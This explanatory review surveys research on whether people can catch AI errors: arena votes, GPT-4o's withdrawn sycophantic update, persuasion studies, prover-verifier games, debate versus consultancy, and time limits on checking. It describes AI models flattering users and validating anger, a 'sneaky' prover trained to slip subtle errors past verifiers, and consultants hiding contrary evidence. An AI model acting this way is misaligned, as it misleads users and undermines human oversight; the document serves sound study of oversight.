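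### How often people vote for the right answer

People often rate AI answers to questions that have no right answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 rated conversations and found that only 12 contained factual claims. Most of the others were requests for recommendations, emotional questions or questions about politics and morals. Nine of the 12 with factual claims contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

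Mathematics allows a more direct test. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) covers 2,773 maths prompts with a definite answer. In about 640 of them (23%), one model was right and the other wrong, and people chose the right one 74% of the time. They did worse on complicated formulas and on calculations that needed precision, such as taxes and discount rates. A language model decided which answers were correct, and its mistakes would probably pull the 74% figure towards 50%, so people may have been somewhat more accurate than the figure suggests.

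Even so, 74% is low when people see a right and a wrong answer side by side. Someone who asks a chatbot to work out a discount rate probably doesn't know the answer, and may not redo the calculation to check the replies.

People seem to judge answers better when they can try them out. On BigCodeArena, users can run the programs that models write before they vote. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code and voted again on 470 conversations. They agreed with the users 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). In a similar check on 100 Search Arena votes, three experts agreed with users only 68% of the time, excluding ties.

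The difference may partly reflect the questions, since requests for analysis or advice leave more room for disagreement than requests for a working program. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. In *SciArena* (2025), the site's own researchers reviewed 133 votes by other scientists and judged 9% of them incorrect and another 17% acceptable but debatable.

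### Voters have become harder to please

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people judged the same AI models more harshly over time. The study used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions of GPT-4. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. In the 14 pairs that users had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. If people were simply becoming easier to impress, their ratings of old models should have stayed the same or improved.

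Newcomers with higher standards account for only part of this. The researchers tracked voters by network address and found that the same voters also became harsher over time. The increase remained after they controlled for the language, difficulty and subject of the prompts, though they had to rely on labels because they didn't have the prompts' text.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Approval is therefore a poor measure of progress over time, because voters' standards rose as the models improved. Comparisons were much more reliable. Whenever the same two models were compared during 2024, the stronger one won the same share of the decisive votes.

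It isn't clear whether the harsher voters were also more accurate. They may have come to expect more, and so would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Or they may have learned to notice flaws they used to miss. Chen and colleagues count both changes as becoming pickier, and their data don't record which answers were correct. The votes end in August 2024, so they don't cover the later models that reason at length before answering.

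### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User ratings helped produce an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began to withdraw on 28 April 2025, three days after it finished releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

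OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It also named other possible causes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and called this an early assessment. Since it published no data, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

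OpenAI again gave user approval too much weight when it decided to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

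A user can give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply without misjudging any fact. The users in the trial may have enjoyed the conversations, and the harm may have shown only later, or only in people who were angry or distressed. Accordingly, OpenAI's remedy changes when and how the company measures satisfaction and doesn't ask users to check replies more carefully.

### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments measure how far AI can move people's opinions, which helps show what makes AI text convincing. They can't measure how often people accept wrong answers, because someone who changes their mind about a tax policy after talking to a chatbot may have heard good arguments, and there is often no correct opinion to compare theirs with. Judges in AI debate experiments, by contrast, have to name the right answer, so they can be scored on accuracy.

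The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making models bigger mattered less, as did tailoring arguments to the individual. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without making it more capable in general.

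The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the models and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. They attribute the gain in persuasion to the models' ability to produce a lot of relevant information quickly. Claims may be less accurate when a model makes more of them. Any inaccuracies people noticed didn't reduce the models' persuasiveness enough to cancel the gain.

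*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which Hackenburg also co-wrote, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They were still more persuasive when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

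The advantage again seems to come from the quantity of information. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply speed and message length, the experts could match it after coaching. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. That is a large effect on behaviour, but donating to a children's charity isn't an error, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether donors believed anything false.

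## Does training only for correct answers make outputs harder to check?

When a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model without human ratings by rewarding it only for getting them right. This removes the incentive to win people over. Many reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, learned largely this way. But this training gives a model no incentive to write working that people can follow, and in a 2024 experiment it made solutions to simple maths problems harder for people to check.

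### What the reward leaves out

A correctness reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a known one. A clear three-line solution and a page of muddled repetition get the same reward if both reach the correct answer. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rules that scored the answer and the output format but did not directly assess the content of the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes before its answer. Kimi K1.5's developers also judged its traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer.

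Reinforcement learning for correct answers can move models away from the style they learned from human-written text, because it strengthens any habit that makes a right answer more likely, even if the habit makes the text harder to read. For instance, a model that solves a problem several times has more chances to catch a mistake, but the reader has to get through every attempt. A correctness reward doesn't depend on what people accept, unlike the reward that led to the hard-to-read programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

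In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a text legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. A solution can be legible even if the model found its answer by a different method, because the reader only has to check that the solution is correct.

### The experiment with a 45-second limit

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer.

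The researchers then gave 75 paid evaluators 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and later dropped four who did no better than chance. The evaluators couldn't use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and they got no feedback on their verdicts. Some solutions came from the starting model, which had received only light training on mathematical text, and others came from two later points in training. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each version, so their accuracy couldn't change just because one version was right more often, as it did with Models A and B.

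People judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on the trained model's. The paper shows human accuracy only in charts, on a scale from 65% to 85%. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. If that comparison is with the starting model, accuracy fell from a little over 80% to around 70%. The fall was largest on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to catch its mistakes.

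Longer solutions may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The instructions warned evaluators that they might not have time to read everything, and in 45 seconds they could read a smaller share of a longer solution.

The gold labels are another complication. They depended only on the final answer, but the researchers told evaluators to judge the whole solution, so rejecting bad working that ended in the right answer counted as an error, as with the shortcut solutions in the first section. The paper doesn't report false acceptance and false rejection separately for these solutions, so people may have accepted more wrong solutions, rejected more right ones, or both.

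Kirchner and colleagues also left out problems that a model got right or wrong on all 128 attempts, so the trained model's solutions may have come from harder problems. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because people had no such trouble with a second model that was also better at maths than the starting model but had been trained to write solutions that a weaker model could check.

### The prover–verifier game

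The training method is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores them. The prover sometimes plays a helpful role and sometimes a sneaky one, in which it tries to get wrong solutions past the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues want the two models to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
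- *Soundness*: whenever any prover from the same model family writes a wrong solution, the verifier rejects it.

Completeness requires a model that is always right and a verifier with a false rejection rate of zero. Soundness requires a false acceptance rate of zero, even when a model is trying to fool the verifier. Real models can only approximate these requirements.

Each round of training has three steps.

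1. The researchers show the verifier right and wrong solutions to the same problem and train it to score the right one higher. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting model.
2. They train the prover, telling it at random which role to play. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
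3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restart both models from their original state.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round tends to fail in the next, because the verifier has been trained on examples of it. The sneaky prover has to find subtler errors, and the verifier has to rely more on whether the reasoning is right. The helpful prover then does better by writing solutions that a weak model can recognise as correct.

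The exact reward matters. In the version that worked best, a solution that scores no better than its batch's average earns −1. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if its correctness matches the prover's role, and loses the difference if it doesn't. The researchers also tried a reward that prioritised the role by giving a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't match it. The two roles then developed such different styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise which role had written a solution instead of whether it was correct.

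Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, with the verifier choosing its strategy first and the provers responding as well as they can. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution. Real models can't, and training may not reach an equilibrium, so experiments are still needed to test the method.

The method also depended on the capability gap between the two models. It worked similarly when the verifier's training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced long strings of empty phrases about defining "useful concepts". With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have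 fixed both problems, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

### What happened to human accuracy

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they were about as accurate as on the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. This result, from the main study with 75 evaluators, is the best evidence that text written for a small model to check is also easier for people to check.

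By contrast, people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions was fairly high but fell from round to round. The paper's abstract presents this as a main finding, but the data come from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the solutions over about a month, starting with those from the first round, with a limit of one minute instead of 45 seconds. Fatigue could therefore have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had stayed the same, or practice could have made the measured decline smaller than the true one.

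Other evidence suggests the errors became harder to find. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the wrong solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, so a solution tended to contain one bad step among sound ones. In OpenAI's example, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one used the five in both steps, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its multiplications are all correct, so someone checking only the arithmetic would accept it.

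The researchers retrained the verifier on these tricks but did not retrain the human evaluators. The game can therefore make honest solutions easier for people to check while producing a model that is better at fooling them.

In a variant without roles, the researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and retrained the verifier after each round. This setup is closer to RLHF with a regularly updated reward model. The verifier became harder to exploit, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. These results also come from the flawed pilot.

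### The legibility tax

The model trained in the game was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

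| Model | Problems solved | Human accuracy in judging its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | a little over 80% |
| Trained only for correctness | about 80% | around 70% |
| Helpful prover after the game | about 60% | about the same as for the starting model |

The human figures are estimates from the charts' scale and OpenAI's "nearly twice as many errors", so they could be off by several points.

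A 20-point loss in accuracy would discourage most developers from using the method. Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the loss, because the same text had to serve as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. They suggest letting one model reason without having to be readable, and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter solver, based on Llama 2, only to be correct. In a game similar to the original, a translator then rewrote its solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer. The translator kept that answer on 99.8% of test problems, and accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.9%. A model trained in their version of the original game got only 22.3% right, though they note that this figure may be so low partly because the model had no room to reason before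 writing its proof.

They ran no human study. In the samples they looked at, the translated solutions became shorter and better organised, which suggests people would find them easier to read. But the solver was wrong on 43% of problems, and the translator had to write up those answers too. A tidy explanation of a wrong answer could make the error easier to spot or easier to believe, and only a test with human evaluators could show which.

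### Reading the working of newer reasoning models

Newer models have long since replaced those in the 2024 experiment, and grade-school maths is now easy for the best systems. Nobody seems to have repeated the timed test with a current reasoning model. Human studies since then have mostly examined how hard reasoning traces are to follow.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of reasoning for questions about which events overlapped in time. The first was the raw trace of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, a short summary of that trace and an explanation based on it. A fixed procedure generated the fourth, a simple trace, from the relevant facts. Each of 100 participants rated five examples of one kind.

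| Kind of reasoning | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation based on the trace | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Trace generated by a fixed procedure | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The raw traces also scored lowest on every other measure of how understandable the reasoning was. Yet three of the four smaller models were most accurate when trained on the raw traces. The reasoning that was most useful for training was the hardest for people to read, much as in the OpenAI experiment. The questions needed only one or two facts, so a long trace added little for a human reader, and the gap may be smaller on problems that need long reasoning.

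In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in reasoning traces described the traces as too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of how the conclusions followed from the premises when the model corrected itself or jumped to a new step. Some looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself, and some checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

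Researchers have also begun to score legibility automatically, but their definitions differ. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures a trace's length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can finish a partial trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts a trace as legible if the user could follow it unaided, even if the reasoning is confused or explores wrong paths. A high score on that scale doesn't mean a person would catch an error, the ability that Kirchner and colleagues tested.

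Many users never see the raw trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, produce a trace, a summary meant for people and a final answer. Bhambri and colleagues found that summaries are much easier to follow, but they didn't test whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked for summaries of under 100 words, which could easily omit the step where the reasoning went wrong.

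## Do stronger models fool people more when the questions stay the same?

In the OpenAI experiment on word problems, people's accuracy fell most on the questions that the model couldn't reliably solve. Those were probably also the hardest questions for people to check, so the fall is difficult to interpret. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are mostly on hard questions, so its false acceptance rate can be higher than a weaker model's even if none of its answers is more convincing.

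### How the mix of questions changes the result

In an invented example, a weak model and a strong model answer the same questions. People catch 80% of wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever model wrote them.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions | 20 | 2 |
| Errors on hard questions | 30 | 18 |
| Easy errors that people catch | 16 | 1.6 |
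| Hard errors that people catch | 12 | 7.2 |
| Share of all errors caught | 56% | 44% |

People miss 56% of the strong model's errors and 44% of the weak model's, although they check each kind of question equally well for both models. The strong model is still safer to use, because people miss about 11 of its errors, compared with 22 of the weak model's.

This selection effect can't push the share of errors caught below 40%, the rate for hard questions. If people caught only 34% of the strong model's errors, something else must have changed too. Suppose they caught 70% of its easy errors and 30% of its hard ones, for a total of 6.8 out of 20 (34%). Of the 22-point fall from the weak model, 12 points would come from the mix of questions and 10 from errors being harder to catch on questions of the same difficulty. A researcher who knew only the two overall rates couldn't separate these two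 effects.

The same effect can also make people seem to have become better at checking. If the strong model had improved mainly on hard questions, and still made 18 errors on easy questions but only 12 on hard ones, people would catch 64% of its errors.

Here, "hard" has to mean hard to check, which isn't always the same as hard to answer. A long anagram may take minutes to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution in seconds.

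### Ways to hold the questions fixed

One remedy is to compare only the questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. In the example, if the strong model's 20 errors are all on questions that the weak model also got wrong, people catch 44% of each model's errors on those questions, and the apparent decline disappears. But shared errors become scarce as models improve. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, they share errors on at most 5% of questions, so a researcher who wants 100 shared errors needs at least 2,000 questions. Two wrong answers to the same question can also differ a lot, since one may be nearly right and the other nonsense.

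Researchers can avoid this by telling every model to defend the same wrong answer to the same question, so that only the quality of the argument varies. They can then use every question, including ones the model would have answered correctly. But the model may be defending an answer it would never have given, so the experiment measures how convincing its errors could be rather than how convincing they usually are.

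A third method is to group the questions by difficulty and compare models within each group. The models don't have to make the same errors or be told to defend a wrong answer. But the method works only if the groups reflect how hard the answers are to check and the researchers report people's mistakes separately for each model.

### One adviser defending a fixed answer

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, held the answer fixed. Like Wen and colleagues, they used two-option reading questions from QuALITY, but they let only the models, not the judges, see the stories, which made the models the experts. They chose science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and kept questions that all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of readers in a hurry had.

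In the consultancy arm, one model, the consultant, defended its assigned answer over three rounds, and the judge could question it between rounds. The researchers ran each question twice, with the consultant defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once. The consultant could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

The researchers mostly used best-of-*N* sampling to produce stronger consultants. The consultant wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. This selects for approval without changing the consultant model itself. In some runs, another model also criticised the argument and the consultant revised it.

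With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more selection made consultants more persuasive and the judge less accurate. Since half the answers were right, the judge's accuracy was ½(*a* + 1 − *f*) in the notation of the first section. Accuracy fell because acceptance of wrong answers, *f*, rose by more than acceptance of right ones, *a*. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. In the main test, which used the best of 16 arguments, a consultant's advice barely helped model judges, who scored 54% with it and 48% without it.

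Accuracy in consultancy barely improved with more capable judge models, and taking a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts lowered it by up to half a point. Longer conversations helped, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less willing to go along with the consultant.

The judges in the human study did better, but a consultant arguing for the wrong answer still often misled them. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. These judges scored 78% with a consultant on 47 test questions. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two options scored 60%.

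The researchers then read the transcript behind every mistake. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge had trusted the consultant without plausible evidence. The typical misleading consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and left out the ones that would have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or whether it didn't exist.

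There is less evidence that people do worse as consultants get stronger. In the main human test, every argument was the best of 16 from GPT-4-Turbo. In a separate test with 519 verdicts, people found two weaker consultants, based on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, significantly less persuasive. This agrees with the results from model judges, but the weaker consultants argued about a different batch of 32 questions, so differences in difficulty could partly explain the result.

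The test also showed that people and models don't find the same arguments persuasive. Model judges had rated the Claude adviser 139 points above the GPT-3.5 one on the 400-point scale that chatbot leaderboards use. Yet the two advisers had nearly the same effect on people. The curve showing accuracy falling as consultants improve might therefore have a different shape for human judges.

### Two advisers defending opposite answers

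The debate arm used the same questions and the same kind of selection for persuasiveness, but it gave the opposite result. Two models argued for different answers over three rounds, and each could respond to the other's arguments from earlier rounds. The researchers limited each transcript to 900 words in both arms, so debate didn't give judges more to read.

They measured the debaters' strength in a tournament. Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection, argued over 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo decided who had won. From the results, Khan and colleagues calculated an overall rating for each debater, and separate ratings for how well it defended right answers (*E*_C) and wrong ones (*E*_I). When a debater faces a copy of itself, the probability that the judge picks the right answer is

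1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_I − *E*_C)/400)).

In this formula, accuracy depends only on how much better the debater defends the truth than a falsehood, not on its overall persuasiveness. An advantage of 200 points, for example, gives an accuracy of 76%. In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger advantage when defending the right answer. The researchers then ran debates between copies of each debater on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Stronger debaters also helped when GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1 was the judge.

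In the main test, both model and human judges were more accurate with debate. Models were right 76% of the time, and people were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, so a stronger debater might have prevented the mistake. Asking the debaters questions made no difference to people's accuracy.

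In debate, majority voting also raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 4 points, and combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised human accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. So most mistakes in debates weren't ones that nearly everybody made. But the combined verdicts could come from different debates on the same question, so Khan and colleagues can't say whether voting made up for judges' lapses or debaters' weak arguments.

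A judge who hears only one side sees what that side chooses to reveal, and selecting for persuasiveness makes that choice more misleading. In a debate between two sides, a debater can win by quoting the passage its opponent left out. Greater persuasiveness therefore doesn't always make judges less accurate, but it does when nobody has a reason to point out what is missing, as is the case for most people reading a chatbot's answer.

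Not every debate is likely to produce this result. The judges could rely on verified quotations, and accuracy fell in both arms when the researchers removed these and left only arguments. Also, the experts' only advantage was having more information. In an earlier trial, Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions, where it lacked knowledge and skill rather than access to a text. It scored no better with the debates than without them. The debaters were ordinary 2023 chatbots, long since superseded, and they often conceded when defending a wrong answer to a question outside QuALITY. A model less prone to conceding might argue for wrong answers much better.

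### Grading questions by difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues let models give their own answers and sorted the questions by difficulty. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, in three families: GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (BigScience, an open research project). Some were trained only to continue text, and others were also trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback. All are long superseded, and none used tools or the long reasoning of newer models.

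The questions came from five sets of tasks. For each set, the researchers chose a feature that matched how difficult people expected the questions to be and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail. For example, rearranging "ngiotuq" into a word scores about 50, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35.

In a separate study, participants marked each of the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people could safely rely on the models because errors were rare and people caught them.

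| Task | What made a question harder | Was there a safe range? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | More carrying | Only easy additions |
| Unscrambling anagrams | More letters | Yes, over a wider range |
| Naming the largest city near another | A less well-known city | No |
| Science questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings of difficulty | No |
| Reformatting or editing information | Longer text and more changes | No |

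The two exceptions are tasks where answers are easy to check. On the other three, participants accepted wrong answers too often even when the questions were easy. That undermines the selection effect a little, because the effect depends on people reliably catching errors on easy questions. But Zhou and colleagues counted how often people took a wrong answer for a correct one, which depends on how often the models were wrong as well as how well people checked. Their results therefore can't simply replace the 80% and 40% in the invented example.

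Participants also didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models were wrong more often on hard questions and participants could tell which questions were hard. The researchers plotted human error rates but didn't give the numbers in the text. Futurism, a news site, reported that participants misjudged whether answers were accurate 10% to 40% of the time. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have done better on the graduate-level science questions.

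The models' errors didn't shift towards hard questions as neatly as in the example. Stronger models were right more often overall, but GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and still made mistakes on easy ones. The researchers say a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the same sum is worded differently. Science questions were an exception, because GPT-4 answered them almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. Today's systems make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, so the selection effect is probably stronger for them than for the models in this study.

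Wrong answers can also become more common, without becoming more convincing, because a model avoids fewer questions. The raw models often produced text that nobody would mistake for an answer. Models with further training usually gave a plausible answer instead, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Suppose that two models can't solve the same 100 questions. One avoids 60 and answers 40 wrongly, and the other answers 95 wrongly. If the false acceptance rate is 40% for both, people accept 16 wrong answers from the first model and 38 from the second.

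Zhou and colleagues' results support their warning against relying on people to catch these models' errors. But the results don't show that people are worse at catching GPT-4's errors than GPT-3's on questions of the same difficulty, because the researchers report the human errors by difficulty, not by model.

### Planting the same kind of error in different answers

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used a different control. It took AI answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning, leaving the rest unchanged. A grader model then scored both versions against a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Because the grader was a model, the study doesn't measure how well clinicians catch errors.

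The grader often missed the errors. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the grader most often gave the original and the version with the error the same score. Counting a tie as half a success, it preferred the original 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs, two per pair, and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

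The grader caught errors less often in longer answers, though the correlation was weak (−0.16). It also generally had more trouble detecting errors planted in stronger models' answers. Length accounted for only about 35% to 43% of the difference in detection between the models that wrote the answers.

Farrow and colleagues planted the errors, so the kinds of mistakes stronger models make on their own can't explain the result. But the type of planted error still depended on what the answer contained. A model could plant a dosage error only in an answer that mentioned medication, and dosage errors were among the hardest for rubrics to catch. If stronger models discuss treatment in more detail, their answers have more places for such errors.

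The effect of length might be different for people. A rubric covers a fixed list of facts, so a longer answer has more statements that the rubric doesn't cover. A clinician could notice a dangerous dose anywhere in the text, but might also stop reading carefully before reaching it.

### How much of the decline remains

Wen and colleagues measured the rise in false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so none of it comes from a change in questions. However, they trained the model in an unusual way.

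The decline also appears in the consultancy experiment, where every consultant defended the same answers to the same questions. The evidence there is strong for model judges but only suggestive for people. Both experiments used outputs selected to win approval, either through training against a reward or by a model that picked the most persuasive of several arguments. Under those conditions, people and models become worse at rejecting wrong answers even when the difficulty stays the same, unless someone argues the other side.

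The evidence is much weaker for models that are simply more capable. Kirchner and colleagues found that people were less accurate on solutions from a model trained only to be correct, but the harder problems it failed may explain part of that. Zhou and colleagues controlled for difficulty but didn't separate the models, and Farrow and colleagues separated the models but used an automatic grader. None of these studies gives a false acceptance rate for the same people both with and without matched questions, so we can't tell how much of an ordinary decline in accuracy comes from selection. A rise in false acceptance from an older model to a newer one is therefore poor evidence that the newer model's errors are more convincing when the questions aren't matched, as in the invented example, where the whole 12-point rise came from the questions.

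## How much of the decline comes from too little time to check?

Experiments that compare two models usually give evaluators the same amount of time for each. If the stronger model writes longer or more intricate answers, evaluators can check less of them before time runs out. Their accuracy then falls, even if another ten minutes would have let them find every error. Using the same questions for both models doesn't remove this problem, because two answers to the same question can take very different amounts of time to check.

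Time limits also vary widely between studies, and someone who misses an error in 45 seconds might well catch it in an hour. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds for a maths solution, while Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people had 20 minutes to research each question online. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), whose *QuALITY* reading test Wen and colleagues later used, gave people 45 seconds per question in one check and most of an hour per passage in another.

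### A simple model of checking time

Suppose an evaluator looks for an error at a steady pace, so that in each minute she has the same chance of finding it if she hasn't already. After *t* minutes, the chance that she has found it is

1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the average time she needs. Longer and more complex outputs have a larger *τ*. If *τ* is 10 minutes, she catches 63% of errors in 10 minutes. If a stronger model's outputs raise *τ* to 40 minutes, she catches only 22% in the same time. Giving her 40 minutes brings the figure back to 63%, because only the ratio of *t* to *τ* matters.

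The length of an AI output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), checking time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the checker knows and the consequences of relying on the claim. A one-sentence claim about a drug interaction might take an hour of reading to confirm.

The model also assumes that the evaluator would find every error given enough time, which isn't true if she lacks the knowledge to recognise some of them. Suppose she works as fast as before (*τ* = 10) but can recognise only 35% of the stronger model's errors. The table compares this case with the slow one.

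| Time per output | Original outputs (*τ* = 10) | Slower to check (*τ* = 40) | Only 35% of errors recognisable (*τ* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 22% | 22% |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 39% | 30% |
| 40 minutes | 98% | 63% | 34% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 95% | 35% |

A researcher who allowed only ten minutes would see the same fall, from 63% to 22%, whether evaluators lacked time or knowledge. More time would solve the first problem but hardly help with the second, which calls for training or a better-informed colleague.

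In one set-up of Wen and colleagues' reading task, false acceptance rose from 41% to 65% under a three-minute limit. If slower checking fully explained the rise, *τ* would have roughly doubled, and evaluators would need a little over six minutes per question to bring false acceptance back to 41%. Neither they nor Kirchner and colleagues showed people the same outputs under different time limits, so we can't tell from their results how many of the missed errors evaluators would have found with more time.

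### What happens when people get more time

The QuALITY checks show the largest difference between timed and untimed readers. Freelance writers wrote four-option questions about each passage. In the timed check, five people per question studied the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more seconds to answer. In the untimed check, three to five people spent 50 to 60 minutes reading the whole passage and answering all 20 questions about it.

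Timed readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Untimed readers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time. Both figures are biased in favor of the untimed readers. Question writers earned a bonus for questions that most timed readers got wrong, and the untimed readers' own votes helped to set the gold labels. Pang and colleagues also dropped questions that the untimed readers found ambiguous or on which they had no majority answer.

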